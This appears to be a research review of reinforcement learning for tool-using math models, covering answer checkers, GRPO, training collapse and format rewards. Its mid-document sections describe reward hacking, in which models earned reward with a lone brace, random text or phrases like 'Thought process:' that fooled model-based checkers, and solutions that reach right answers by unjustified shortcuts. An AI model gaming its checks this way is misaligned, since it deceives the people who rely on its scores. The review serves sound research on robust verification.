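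This matters a great deal at k = 1, because training in text alone usually raises single-attempt accuracy, but it probably matters less at k = 256. If such training rarely increases the number of problems a model can solve in many attempts, as the earlier studies suggest, a trained text model would not have done much better than the original. The untrained model may still have lost some answers by exceeding the length limit, which training teaches a model to stay within.

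The same problem affects Lin and Xu's claim that tools help beyond calculation. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how far an algorithm could solve each problem. Even on the problems with the lowest ratings, the tool model led by about 9 points at 256 attempts. They attribute this to the model using code to test conjectures before it attempts a proof. But if part of the lead came from training, we would also expect the tool model to lead on these problems, where code should help least. They then developed a way to encourage earlier calls, which changed how the model used the tool but not its accuracy.

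Cheng and colleagues provide a cleaner test at one attempt per problem, because they ran the same trained models with and without Python. On BeyondAIME, the 4B model scored 12.8 points higher with the interpreter, and the 30B model scored 11.5 points higher. A difference in training cannot explain these gaps, so they are good evidence that the interpreter itself helps once a model has learned to use it, even if the share of code in the model's responses is a poor measure of that learning.

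## Mid-2025: the answer check and the first signs that training fools it

The accuracy figures for tool-using models depend on an answer check, and a similar check decides the reward during training. When the check makes a mistake, training reinforces a wrong response or suppresses a right one. In 2025 researchers began to measure these mistakes, and some saw models learn to earn rewards with meaningless answers.

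### From a boxed answer to a reward

Most answer checks are programs with hand-written rules. Math-Verify, a widely used one from Hugging Face, works in three steps, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. It first searches the response with a list of text patterns, from the most specific answer format to the loosest. If a pattern matches in several places, Math-Verify tries the last match first. It then converts the match into an expression for SymPy, a Python library for algebra, and compares that expression with the reference answer.

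The search can fail even when the answer is correct. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* describes a model that gave the correct perimeter of a triangle, 14 + 7√2 inches, but an older check found no answer because the model had not introduced it with the expected words.

Developers reduce this risk by requiring the final answer in a box. *rStar2-Agent* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looks for the box inside a pair of answer tags and then applies Math-Verify. It runs the check in the code sandbox because comparing some answers takes long enough to hold up training.

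Some checks skip the algebra. The one supplied with VERL, a popular software package for reinforcement learning, mostly compares strings of characters.

### Right answers rejected, wrong answers accepted

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, give two examples of right answers that a rule-based check rejected. One problem asks how many times the diagonals of a convex polygon with n sides cross inside it, if no three diagonals meet at one point. Every choice of four corners produces one crossing, so the reference answer is C_n^4, the number of ways to choose four corners out of n. The model gave the same number as n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24, but the rules did not match the two notations.

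The reference answer to the other problem is π/4, and the model wrote 45°, the same angle in degrees.

Under GRPO, such a rejection can push the model away from good reasoning. Suppose all eight responses in a group find the correct angle, but seven write π/4 and one writes 45°. The 45° response gets an advantage of about −2.65, and every step of its solution becomes less likely. If all eight write 45°, the model learns nothing from the problem.

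A check can also be too loose. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) accepts any number within 5% of the reference. That makes sense for rounded results in physics, but it would accept every whole number from 665 to 733 for the AIME problem whose answer is 699.

### Right answers from guesses and searches

A more accurate check would fix these errors, but it would still accept a correct guess because it evaluates only the answer. It also would not help if the reward ignored correctness, as when Shao and colleagues rewarded any boxed answer.

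*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes ways a model can reach a right answer by wrong reasoning. In one case, the answer is m + n. Both 9 + 20 and 7 + 22 equal 29, so a solution with the wrong pair passes the answer check. In another, the model solves a wrong equation, gets x = −827, and writes the correct value, 73, on the next line without justification.

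A model with an interpreter can also find an answer by writing a short program that tries thousands of candidates. This method is valid if the program covers every case. One of Shang and colleagues' problems asks how many ways there are to color a 3-by-3 grid with three colors under certain conditions. Their model wrote a program that tested all 19,683 colorings and found 24, which is the right answer if the code is correct.

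A search that covers only some cases does not prove an answer, even if its output looks convincing. In an example from Lin and Xu, the model derived a candidate value of √3 from a simple case, then ran numerical experiments on other cases. Lin and Xu present this as a strength of tool use, and it is a sensible way to form a conjecture, but an outcome reward is the same whether or not the model goes on to prove it.

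Ren and colleagues tried to measure how often models take such shortcuts. Eleven models solved problems in text, without code tools, and a panel of language models judged whether each solution had skipped the step the problem was meant to test. The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% of those to contest problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-written questions. Among answers marked correct on the harder problems, the flagged share ranged from 8.2% to 44.1%, depending on the model.

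They call these figures lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that human experts confirmed. But it also flagged 17% of the solutions the experts considered sound. At those error rates, false alarms outnumber misses whenever fewer than about 30% of solutions really take a shortcut, so the smaller figures may be too high.

Ren and colleagues also define a shortcut strictly. In their main mathematical example, the task is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested nearby primes until the product matched. They count this as a shortcut because it replaces the intended number theory, even though the multiplication proves the answer is right, since a whole number has only one prime factorization.

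### Do code tools make it worse?

Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, compared seven commercial models with and without a Python interpreter. They selected 1,679 competition problems for which a language model judged code to be useful but not enough for a full solution, and tested the models on 1,000 of them. For the solutions with correct answers, they used three measures of reasoning:

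- GPT-5 compared the two solutions and chose the one with fewer errors.
- A language model counted the steps of a reference solution that were missing.
- A model trained to grade individual steps scored each solution.

| Average over seven models | Text only | With interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (%) | 37.8 | 43.3 |
| Preferred by GPT-5 (%) | 52.4 | 47.6 |
| Reference steps missing (%) | 46.2 | 48.8 |
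| Score for individual steps (%) | 76.7 | 71.1 |

On average, the interpreter raised accuracy and slightly lowered the quality of the reasoning, but this pattern did not hold for every model. Accuracy rose most for OpenAI's o4-mini (19.3 points) and Claude Opus 4 (12.5 points), and GPT-5 preferred both models' solutions with code. A model with an interpreter probably also solves some harder problems, whose reference solutions have more steps to miss.

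The gap grew with the number of calls, which Fatahi Bayat and colleagues attribute to reliance on the tool. The pattern is only suggestive, because harder problems may lead to both more calls and weaker arguments. The kinds of error are more informative. With the interpreter, the models made fewer mistakes in arithmetic and algebra but more unjustified inferences and assumptions, as one would expect if programs were replacing arguments.

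They also read 70 correct solutions themselves, the ten most suspicious from each model, and found that computation had replaced necessary reasoning in 38 of them (54.3%). Because they chose the most suspicious solutions, the figure is a poor guide to how common the problem is overall.

Training can counteract the habit. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write pairs of solutions with the same results, where one solution relied heavily on tool output, and trained the model to prefer the other one. GPT-5 preferred the retrained model's solutions to the original's in 58.2% of comparisons, and accuracy rose slightly, from 27.0% to 27.6%. An outcome reward could not have taught this preference, because it would have given both solutions in a pair the same score.

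### How many right answers the rules miss

Huang and colleagues mainly study the answer check. They took 1,000 problems from each of four public training collections and had models write two responses to each problem. GPT-4o then decided whether each answer matched the reference. Its decisions agreed closely with two human annotators' on a sample of 1,000, including some from another collection.

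They tested three rule-based checks on responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a strong reasoning model. About 99% or more of the answers that the checks accepted were right. The table gives each check's recall, the percentage of right answers it accepted.

| Check | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL (compares strings) | 92 | 86 | 89 | 78 | 86 |
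| Qwen-Math (parses) | 95 | 94 | 94 | 86 | 92 |
| Math-Verify (parses) | 95 | 94 | 95 | 88 | 93 |

Huang and colleagues' main finding is that rules reject 14% of right answers, but that figure is for the string comparison. The two checks that parse mathematics reject 7% or 8%.

The misses become more common as models improve, because stronger models solve problems with more complicated answers. The rules do much worse outside mathematics. On WebInstruct-Verified, which includes physics and finance, the three checks accepted only 35% to 58% of right answers.

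### A language model as a second opinion

A language model can recognize that 45° and π/4 are the same angle without a special rule. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared Math-Verify with 13 model-based checks on 168 difficult cases, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the correct verdict in 95.24% of cases. In training experiments, a strong model-based check mattered most when the answers were hard to verify.

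Huang and colleagues combined the two kinds of check in a hybrid. Math-Verify checks every answer first, and a small language model rechecks only those that Math-Verify rejects. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as the small model, recall on DeepScaleR rose from 93.5% to 96.8%, while the share of accepted answers that were right fell slightly, from 99.5% to 98.6%.

The language model can change the rules' rejection to an acceptance but never the reverse, so the rules can't stop a wrong answer that fools the model.

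Huang and colleagues then tried to improve the second check by fine-tuning it. They had the small model judge responses to 1,000 problems several times each, kept the judgments that agreed with GPT-4o, and trained the model on about 20,000 of them. This made the check better by the usual standard for choosing one. On answers that Math-Verify had rejected, its recall rose from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were right rose from 68% to 73%.

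### The training runs

They used these checks to train the Qwen2.5-7B base model with GRPO, sampling eight responses per problem. The model reasoned in text, without an interpreter. At each checkpoint, they sampled 1,000 training problems and had GPT-4o score the model's answers. If the training reward rose above GPT-4o's score, the model was probably gaming the answer check.

The training reward and GPT-4o's score stayed close together when the answer check used rules alone or added the untrained language model. With the fine-tuned version, they separated after about 450 steps. The training reward surged while GPT-4o's score fell steeply, and benchmark accuracy collapsed.

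The model had found two kinds of answer that the fine-tuned check accepted. One was a single symbol, such as an opening brace. For the sum 1/10 + 2/20 + 3/30, whose reference answer is 0.3, the model answered with only an opening brace. The check treated the brace as the set {0.3}, supplying the missing number itself, and then treated a one-element set as equivalent to its element.

The other was a long string of random characters. In one case, the reference answer was 2039191, and the check copied out the string and marked it equivalent to that answer without giving a reason.

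GRPO quickly reinforces such a trick once the model finds it. On a hard problem, the response with the accepted brace may be the only one in its group to earn a reward, which gives it the largest possible advantage. The same trick can also earn a reward on any other problem.

The next table gives the best result from each run. The first two columns show averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and the last shows accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The general-verifier is a model that other researchers had trained to check answers.

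| Check used in training | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Skywork-OR1 | Trained on WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules and untrained model | 57.3 | – | – |
| Rules and general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rules and fine-tuned model | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

The fine-tuned check failed on all three collections, so its collapse was not a fluke. The evidence that the untrained version is safe comes from a single run. Accepting more right answers gave a modest gain each time the second check did not fail, from 1.9 to 3.6 points over the rules.

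### What made one check exploitable

Two other fine-tuned checks showed no sign of being gamed, so fine-tuning does not necessarily make a check easier to fool. Huang and colleagues tested all the checks with 13 kinds of meaningless or manipulative answers, including stray symbols, random text and claims that the answer had already been verified. The recall figures in this table cover only answers that Math-Verify had rejected.

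| Second check | Recall | Fooled by probes, average | Gaming seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 1.5B model | 49% | 12.3% | no |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 62% | 18.8% | yes |
| general-verifier | 86% | 7.7% | no |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 78% | 0.4% | no |

The check that the probes fooled most often was also the one that failed in training. A check's recall does not predict this failure. xVerify-3B-Ia was the most robust. It gives its verdict without reasoning first, so there is no intermediate text for a strange answer to disrupt. When Huang and colleagues trained with it, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's score.

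The probes do not fully explain the difference between the two versions of the 1.5B model. Random text fooled the untrained version 20.8% of the time and the fine-tuned one 10.6%, yet random text was one of the tricks that worked against the fine-tuned version during training. Huang and colleagues suspect the model in training was not strong enough to discover the untrained version's weaknesses.

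The two versions also had different prompts, which may account for part of what looks like an effect of fine-tuning. The untrained version's prompt contained only the two answers and an instruction to reject nonsense, with a random string as the example. The fine-tuned version's prompt also included the original question but not that instruction. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that removing the question from the prompt makes such checks considerably harder to fool.

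Zhao and colleagues also show that an untrained check can fail. They used a general-purpose Qwen model with 72 billion parameters as the check, and the model in training came to write little more than phrases such as "Thought process:", which the check accepted. In Huang and colleagues' probes, the same 72B model was among the hardest to fool. The two groups used different prompts and different tricks, so a check that resists one set of probes may still be fooled in training.

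### Does a simple reward prevent gaming?

Developers of tool-using models have defended outcome rewards as protection against reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without getting better at the task. Feng and colleagues left out any reward for working code partly to prevent this, and Shang and colleagues write that rewarding only the answer "effectively avoids reward hacking".

The argument is sound as it applies to side rewards. If working code earned extra reward, a model could collect it by running trivial programs. When only the answer counts, a trivial program earns nothing by itself, though it can still become more common by appearing in correct responses. Shang and colleagues give an example of a different problem with side rewards, which is that penalties for failed code can discourage a model from exploring early in training.

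But the model in Huang and colleagues' experiment was also rewarded only for its answer, and it got that reward by outputting single braces. A simple reward removes the incentive to satisfy anything except the answer check, but a model can still learn to fool that check.

Shang and colleagues protect against false matches mainly through their choice of check and data. They check answers with rules, which rarely accept a wrong answer, and train only on problems whose answers are whole numbers. They added this restriction because rule-based checks can fail to match (a + b)(b + c)(c + a) with (a + c)(c + b)(b + a), which is the same product rearranged. Whole numbers have little notation that a check could parse wrongly, and a stray symbol or random text will almost never match one.

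Choosing problems with whole-number answers makes the check more reliable, but it may also make it easier for a model with an interpreter to earn the reward without a proof. Ren and colleagues suggest, but do not establish, that whole-number answers are easier to find by search than formulas. A program can try candidate numbers until one fits, but it can't easily list every possible formula.

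## Late 2025: several calls in one solution, tool errors and unstable training

Training can become unstable when a model can call the interpreter several times in one response, even if the answer check is reliable. In September 2025, Xue and colleagues compared two ways of training with Python. In the single-turn run, the model wrote one stretch of text with at most one program. In the multi-turn run, it could read the program's output and write further turns. The single-turn run improved smoothly, but in the multi-turn run accuracy collapsed and the updates to the model repeatedly became enormous.

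### How tool output can lead to nonsense

Interpreter output often looks unlike the text a model saw in pretraining. After reading it, the model spreads probability over more tokens and more often picks very unlikely ones. Those tokens become part of the next turn's input, which drifts further from pretraining text. In one response that Xue and colleagues plotted token by token, the first turn consisted of likely tokens, unlikely stretches appeared in the second and third, and the fourth was nonsense. Masking the output doesn't prevent this, because the model still reads it.

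Another example is an AIME problem about circles packed inside a triangle. The model's program converted a rounded decimal to a fraction, and the interpreter printed 4822752356869193/2251799813685248. The model wrote that this seemed too complex and started again in prose, which soon broke down into strings of loosely related geometry words. The odd fraction may not have caused the breakdown, because the model's geometry was already wrong. The fraction is about 2.14, and the correct value is 192/5.

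### Why unlikely tokens cause huge updates

Before choosing a token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient describes how training pushes those scores. Xue and colleagues derive its size at the position where the model wrote token c:

*gradient size = (m ÷ Σm) × ρ × g × |A| × √(1 − 2P(c) + ΣP(j)²)*

The first factor is 1 divided by the number of tokens the model wrote, or 0 for interpreter output. The ratio ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. The factor g is 0 if clipping removes the token's contribution and 1 otherwise, and A is the advantage. P(c) is the token's current probability, and the last sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

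If the model gives c a probability of 99% and a single alternative 1%, the square root is about 0.014. If it gives c only 0.1% and the alternative 99.9%, the square root is about 1.41, a hundred times larger. The square root can never exceed √2, so it can keep gradients large but cannot make them explode.

The ratio ρ can become large because training uses each batch of responses for several updates. If one update raises a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio is 100, whereas a token that started at 0.5 cannot have a ratio above 2.

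Clipping doesn't help when the response is wrong, because it then excludes only tokens whose probability has already fallen far enough. A token whose probability has risen still contributes to the update, however large its ratio. Xue and colleagues also cap the size of the whole update, but the cap scales down every token's contribution in proportion, so a few extreme tokens can still dominate it.

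### One penalty for every call

A late breakdown also affects the calls before it. Suppose all eight responses in a group begin with a useful call. Four answer immediately after it, and two of those are correct. The other four make more calls, but three of them break down in a later turn, leaving one correct.

With three correct responses out of eight, each correct one has an advantage of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. The advantages add up to +1.03 for the responses that stopped after one call and −1.03 for those that continued, so the update makes continuing less likely. In the three responses that broke down, the useful first call gets the same −0.77 as the nonsense at the end.

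Xue and colleagues argue that this drives the model back to single-call responses, which offers another explanation for the pattern in the ZeroTIR runs. Continuing did lower the success rate in this group, but the update cannot distinguish the decision to continue from the breakdown that made the continued response fail.

### Dropping responses with a void turn

SimpleTIR's remedy is to leave any response that contains a void turn out of the update. Xue and colleagues define a void turn as one with neither a complete code block nor a final answer, for example because the model stopped in the middle of a program or repeated itself until it ended the turn. Such turns are rare in successful responses. Leaving out the entire response removes both its extreme gradients and the penalty on its good early calls.

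They tested the filter against several alternatives, all starting from the Qwen2.5-7B base model. Because the other runs were unstable, the table gives each one's best score within 1,000 updates.

| Multi-turn training | AIME24 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 20.8 | 73.1 |
| Ignore the least likely tokens | 23.3 | 72.8 |
| Ignore the tokens with the highest ratios | 26.3 | 75.0 |
| Stop at a void turn but keep the response | 26.1 | 77.3 |
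| Drop responses with a void turn | 50.5 | 88.4 |

The text-only baseline scored 22.1% on AIME24, so unfiltered training with an interpreter was slightly worse than having no interpreter at all.

Ignoring the problematic tokens did not solve the problem, which suggests that large gradients were not the only cause. Xue and colleagues argue that the thresholds are hard to tune and that these methods leave the unfair penalty in place. Stopping at a void turn prevents any later nonsense, but it also brought only a small gain. This supports their point about the penalty, although the void turn itself still contributes unlikely tokens.

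In training runs with limits of 1, 5 and 10 turns, a higher limit improved MATH500 scores but brought no clear benefit on AIME24, so the AIME24 result is weaker evidence for the value of repeated calls. Most of the AIME24 gain seems to come from stable training with an interpreter.

SimpleTIR's 32-billion-parameter model scored 59.9% on AIME24, below ReTool's 67.0%, and the paper acknowledges that a cold start helps accuracy. It also reports more varied reasoning from its own model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified correct responses from both models and found that 46.5% of SimpleTIR's used separate programs for separate sub-problems, compared with 18.9% of ReTool's. It found repairs of failed code in 38.0% and 25.8%, respectively.

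### Other explanations for the collapse

In a later comparison, the filter did not help smaller models that already follow instructions. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026), from November, trained these models on MATH problems with up to six turns. The scores are averages over six benchmarks.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, text only | 28.3 | 36.4 |
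| GRPO, several turns with Python | 28.6 | 39.9 |
| SimpleTIR | 27.5 | 39.7 |
| TACA, the study's own method | 33.2 | 43.5 |

Void turns may be less of a problem for instruction-tuned models, which have already learned when to end a turn. But in another multi-turn run, the instruction-tuned 3B model's accuracy rose and then fell below that of text-only training. Its call rate stayed fairly steady, but a growing share of its programs produced errors.

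The study's explanation is that wrong responses often contain more code. Suppose six of eight responses are correct, each with two turns and 100 tokens of code, and two are wrong, each with four turns and 400 tokens. The version of GRPO in the study counts each reward once per turn, which gives correct responses an advantage of about +0.82 and wrong ones about −1.22. Multiplying these by the total code tokens in each group gives about +490 for the correct responses and −980 for the wrong ones. The sum is negative even though most responses are correct, and this happens whenever wrong responses contain more code per turn than correct ones.

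Two further effects make this worse. After a failed call, the model tends to retry, so wrong responses grow longer and contain more penalized code. The algorithm also averages over all tokens in a batch, which gives long responses more weight. That weighting turned the total from positive to negative in 73.6% of batches.

In this run, the negative total reduced the quality of the code but did not make calls rarer. TACA raises the advantages of code tokens whenever their average in a group is negative. It also adjusts the choice between calling the tool and answering directly, according to which did better on that problem, and keeps training on earlier calls from correct responses. Removing any one of these parts lowered the 1.5B model's average score by about 3 points.

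*Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (Hao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a different failure, in general tool use rather than mathematics. Reinforcement learning made the special markers around tool calls too likely, until the 1.5B model wrote little more than a marker opening a call and then one ending the message. The model still performed reasonably when the test used another format, so it had not lost the underlying ability. Training it on worked examples before reinforcement learning kept it stable.

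Training can also collapse because of a mismatch between the fast software that generates responses and the software that trains the model on them, according to work cited in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025). The paper observes that the reward often declines before the final collapse, which suggests a gradual cause rather than a single bad update. These accounts come from different models and tasks, and more than one may be right.

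### Failed calls in correct responses

Even when training stays stable, an outcome reward does little to discourage careless calls. If a program crashes but the model fixes it and answers correctly, the response earns the same reward as one without errors. Shang and colleagues measured the effect in August 2025 while developing rStar2-Agent. Under ordinary GRPO, the share of failed calls within correct responses fell at first, then levelled off at about 15% for Qwen2.5-32B and 10% for Qwen3-14B. Each failure uses extra tokens, because the model has to read an error message and write new code.

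They did not want to penalize failed calls in the reward, so they changed which responses the model learns from:

1. The model writes 32 responses to each problem, twice as many as the update needs.
2. The answer check divides them into correct and wrong.
3. The algorithm keeps a random half of the wrong responses, so the model still learns from many kinds of mistake.
4. It gives each correct response a penalty score. One part is the share of its calls that failed, or 0.5 if it made no calls. The other part is 1 if the response has no marked answer block. Otherwise it is the number of surplus answer blocks divided by the number of turns, up to a maximum of 1.
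5. It keeps half of the correct responses, favoring those with low scores. The probability of keeping one is inversely proportional to its score.
6. GRPO computes advantages from the 16 that remain.

The algorithm keeps 6 of 12 correct responses and 10 of 20 wrong ones. The share of correct responses stays at three-eighths, so the advantages are the same as before. A correct response in which one of four calls failed has a score of 0.25, which gives it twice the weight of a correct response without calls. The published rule divides by the score, which is zero for a clean response, so the software presumably adds a small constant.

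The reward depends only on the answer, but the selection works much like a mild extra reward. It favors tool use over text among correct responses, and a model could in principle improve its score by adding successful calls, going from 0.5 with one failure in two calls to 0.1 with one failure in ten. Unlike a bonus for working code, the selection can never reward a wrong response.

### rStar2-Agent's training

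The cold start used about 222,000 examples of function calls, instruction following and ordinary chat, but none of mathematical reasoning. It lowered the Qwen3-14B base model's MATH500 score from 62.0% to 57.4%. The resulting model's responses were only about 1,000 tokens long, which allowed Shang and colleagues to begin reinforcement learning with a short length limit.

| Stage | Steps | Length limit | Problems | AIME24 | AIME25 |
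|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | – | – | – | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 300 | 8K tokens | 42,000 | 72.1 | 64.2 |
| 2 | 85 | 12K tokens | 42,000 | 77.0 | 64.8 |
| 3 | 125 | 12K tokens | 17,300 harder ones | 80.6 | 69.8 |

By the end of the second stage, the model solved more than 70% of the problems in a batch on every attempt, so it learned nothing from them. For the third stage, the researchers removed every problem that the model had solved in all eight attempts.

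rStar2-Agent's 510 training steps took a week on 64 graphics processors. It is effectively tied with DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and scored 79.8% on AIME24 and 70.0% on AIME25. Comparing it with text-only training from the same base model is more informative. The best such run the paper cites reached 50.4% on AIME24 after 2,000 steps, while rStar2-Agent passed 72% in 300.

The resampling was tested against a model trained with the interpreter and ordinary GRPO for 300 steps. The resampled model was more accurate on both AIME sets throughout, and its responses were shorter. The share of failed calls in its correct responses also kept falling. Both runs made the same number of updates, but the resampled run generated twice as many responses, so resampling saves generation time only if its responses are less than half as long as the other run's.

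A stricter filter also helped in *Tool-Aware Optimization with Entropy Guidance for Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It removed responses with failed tool execution, along with some that offered little basis for comparison, and raised a Qwen2.5-7B model's AIME24 score from 10.6% to 29.2%. The low score without the filter suggests that the unfiltered run was unstable, so part of the gain may come from preventing collapse.

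### What did not work

Shang and colleagues also describe two failed experiments. In the first, they discarded responses that exceeded the length limit instead of counting them as wrong. Other developers had recommended this because a sound solution may run out of space. The share of overlong responses went up. Many were repetitive, and without a penalty, training did nothing to discourage the repetition.

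This seems to conflict with SimpleTIR, where discarding bad responses worked much better than penalizing them. One possible reason is that void turns come with extreme gradients, while repetitive text consists mostly of likely tokens and is safe to train on. Neither group tested the other's rule, so this is a guess.

In the second experiment, the resampling was less likely to keep correct responses with repeated phrases. Accuracy fell because the rule penalized useful checking along with pointless repetition. For example, a model that runs nearly the same program on two different inputs may be verifying its result.

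Training also collapsed when they continued past step 510. They tried more varied sampling, a longer length limit, up to 20 rounds of tool use, looser clipping and resetting the optimizer, which tracks past updates, but none of these helped. They suspect the model had reached the limit of what it learned in pretraining. However, none of these changes removed responses with void turns, so the cause Xue and colleagues propose is still possible.

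### Branching to find useful calls

Uncertainty after tool output is not always harmful. Shang and colleagues found that many of the positions where rStar2-Agent was least certain of the next token came just after an interpreter response, where the model began to check a result or diagnose an error. In January 2026, Li, Xu and colleagues used such positions to decide where a model should try a tool call, in *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees*.

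DART is a method for models that already reason at length in prose and don't use code while they think, even when prompted to. For each problem, the model first writes two ordinary responses. The software finds the six most uncertain positions that directly follow the end of a clause, excluding the last fifth of each response. It then inserts a short hint that ends by opening a code block, choosing a combination of position and hint to which the model assigns a relatively high probability. The model continues from that point twice, each time writing a program, reading the output and finishing the solution. Three rounds of branching bring the total to eight responses, with some shared beginnings. The hints are used only in training.

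The tree allows different parts of a response to have different advantages. Let r be the share of correct answers among all the responses that pass through a segment. The segment's advantage is

*A = (r − r of the whole tree) + (r − r of the segment it branches from)*

Suppose four of the eight responses are correct, and three of the eight share an opening. The original of these three continues in prose and is wrong, while the other two continue with code and are correct. The opening has r = 2/3 and an advantage of +0.33. Each continuation with code gets +0.83, and the one in prose gets −1.17. Ordinary GRPO would give −1 to every token of the wrong response, including the opening it shares with the two correct ones.

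| Training of Qwen3-4B-Thinking | AIME24 | AIME25 | Calls per response, AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2 | 46.4 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning in text | 69.2 | 61.5 | 0 |
| DART | 73.5 | 65.6 | 10.7 |
| DART, one advantage per response | 70.6 | 61.7 | 6.8 |
| DART, branching at random positions | 66.8 | 60.3 | 9.8 |

Without separate advantages, the model still made nearly seven calls per response but did barely better than the text-only model. With random branching, it made almost ten calls and did worse. Both parts of the method seem to matter, though a difference of 3 or 4 points is only about one AIME problem. On Qwen3-8B, DART scored 57.6% on AIME25, below the 61.1% for Lin and Xu's method, which adds a reward for early code.

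Li and colleagues also report that for 36% of all training problems, at the start of training, at least one response with code was correct while the responses in prose failed. This figure overstates the benefit of code, because each tree contains six attempts with code and only two without.

Scoring each turn by fixed rules takes less computation to divide the credit. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) did this and improved on GRPO by a relative 3.0% across five mathematics benchmarks. For a model that scores 50%, that would be 1.5 percentage points.

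### Writing code now and running it later

All these methods run a program as soon as the model finishes writing it. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO*, from May 2026, separates writing code from running it. The model can write a function, continue in prose and add more code, and nothing runs until it produces a special execution token. The software then joins all the waiting code into one program and runs it. The model can therefore put off running a definition that doesn't affect the next step, but run code immediately when it needs the result to decide how to proceed.

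Delaying execution removes some of the unexpected output that can disrupt a model's reasoning. Output that arrived at the wrong moment interrupted 4.98% of sampled Qwen3-8B responses with immediate execution and 0.68% with delayed execution. With delayed execution, the model also used more of its code for intermediate steps and less for redundant checks at the end.

The execution token is part of the model's ordinary vocabulary, so the model chooses between running its code and writing any other token in a single step. The researchers derive an extra term for the training objective that imitates a two-level decision, first whether to run the code and then, if not, which token to write. The reward remains 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and all reinforcement learning runs keep SimpleTIR's filter for void turns.

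| Average over six benchmarks | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleTIR, immediate execution | 41.9 | 59.8 | 62.0 |
| SimpleTIR, delayed execution | 44.6 | 61.6 | 63.8 |
| Delayed execution with the extra term | 46.6 | 63.8 | 66.3 |

Delaying execution added about 2 to 3 points to SimpleTIR, and the extra term added another 2 to 2.5. Delay helped less consistently with other algorithms. With DAPO, it raised the 8B model's average by 2.9 points but lowered the 1.7B model's by 3.2. Small models may be worse at keeping track of code that has not run yet, but SimpleTIR's gain at the same size suggests the training algorithm also matters.

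## Late 2025: extra rewards for format, working code and early calls

Xue et al. and Shang et al. made training more stable by choosing which responses the model learns from, but still based the reward only on the answer. Other developers changed the reward in 2025, adding credit for using the required tags or for calling the interpreter more often or sooner, and subtracting it for programs that crash.

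An extra reward can have more effect than its stated size suggests, because GRPO divides every reward by the standard deviation of its group. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, a bonus of 0.1 matters little next to the reward of 1 for a correct answer. But if all the answers are right, or all are wrong, only the bonus varies, and GRPO scales it up until it has about as much effect as a difference in correctness normally would.

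### Credit for the right tags

A format reward is an extra reward for using the required tags or call syntax, or a penalty for failing to use them. It helps most when a model rarely produces a call that the software can read. Suppose one response in a hundred contains a readable call, and one in ten of those ends in a correct answer. Rewarding only the answer then reinforces the syntax in one response in a thousand, while a format reward reinforces it in one in a hundred.

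TorchRL, PyTorch's library for reinforcement learning, includes a typical reward of this kind for the MATH problems, though it applies to the answer rather than the tool call. A correct answer between answer tags earns 1, a wrong answer between valid tags earns 0.1, and anything else earns 0.

If two of eight responses to a hard problem have valid tags and none is correct, the two tagged responses each get an advantage of +1.73 and the others each get −0.58. A plain outcome reward would give the same advantages if two of the eight responses were correct. Lowering the format reward from 0.1 to 0.01 would not change these advantages, because the standard deviation of the rewards would also shrink tenfold.

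A single correct response makes the effect of the tags small again relative to that of correctness. If one response is correct, three are wrong but tagged, and four are wrong and untagged, the advantages are about +2.62, −0.20 and −0.51, respectively. Training then discourages tagged wrong answers, but less than untagged ones.

On problems the model never solves, it can therefore get the format reward for any guess inside the tags. This may even favor giving up early, since a long attempt can hit the length limit before the answer tag. The incentive ends once every response has the tags, because all responses in an all-wrong group then get the same reward. This makes a format reward safer than a bonus that can keep growing.

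A format reward also makes accuracy gains harder to interpret. Shao and colleagues found that rewarding any boxed answer can be enough to raise a model's score.

### Fixing the format in the worked examples

Developers can also teach the format before reinforcement learning begins. For *AgentMath*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2025) started with prose solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and had another model replace the difficult calculations with code, much as Feng and colleagues did for ReTool. They then cleaned the results in stages and, after each stage, trained the Qwen3-8B base model on 20,000 examples.

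| Worked examples used for training | AIME24 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|
| As first rewritten | 35.3 | 25.7 |
| With consistent tags | 47.4 | 40.1 |
| With code that runs | 52.8 | 44.8 |
| With real outputs in place of guessed ones | 56.3 | 48.3 |
| With examples of repairing failed code | 58.6 | 50.8 |
| With selective masking of interpreter output | 60.5 | 53.3 |

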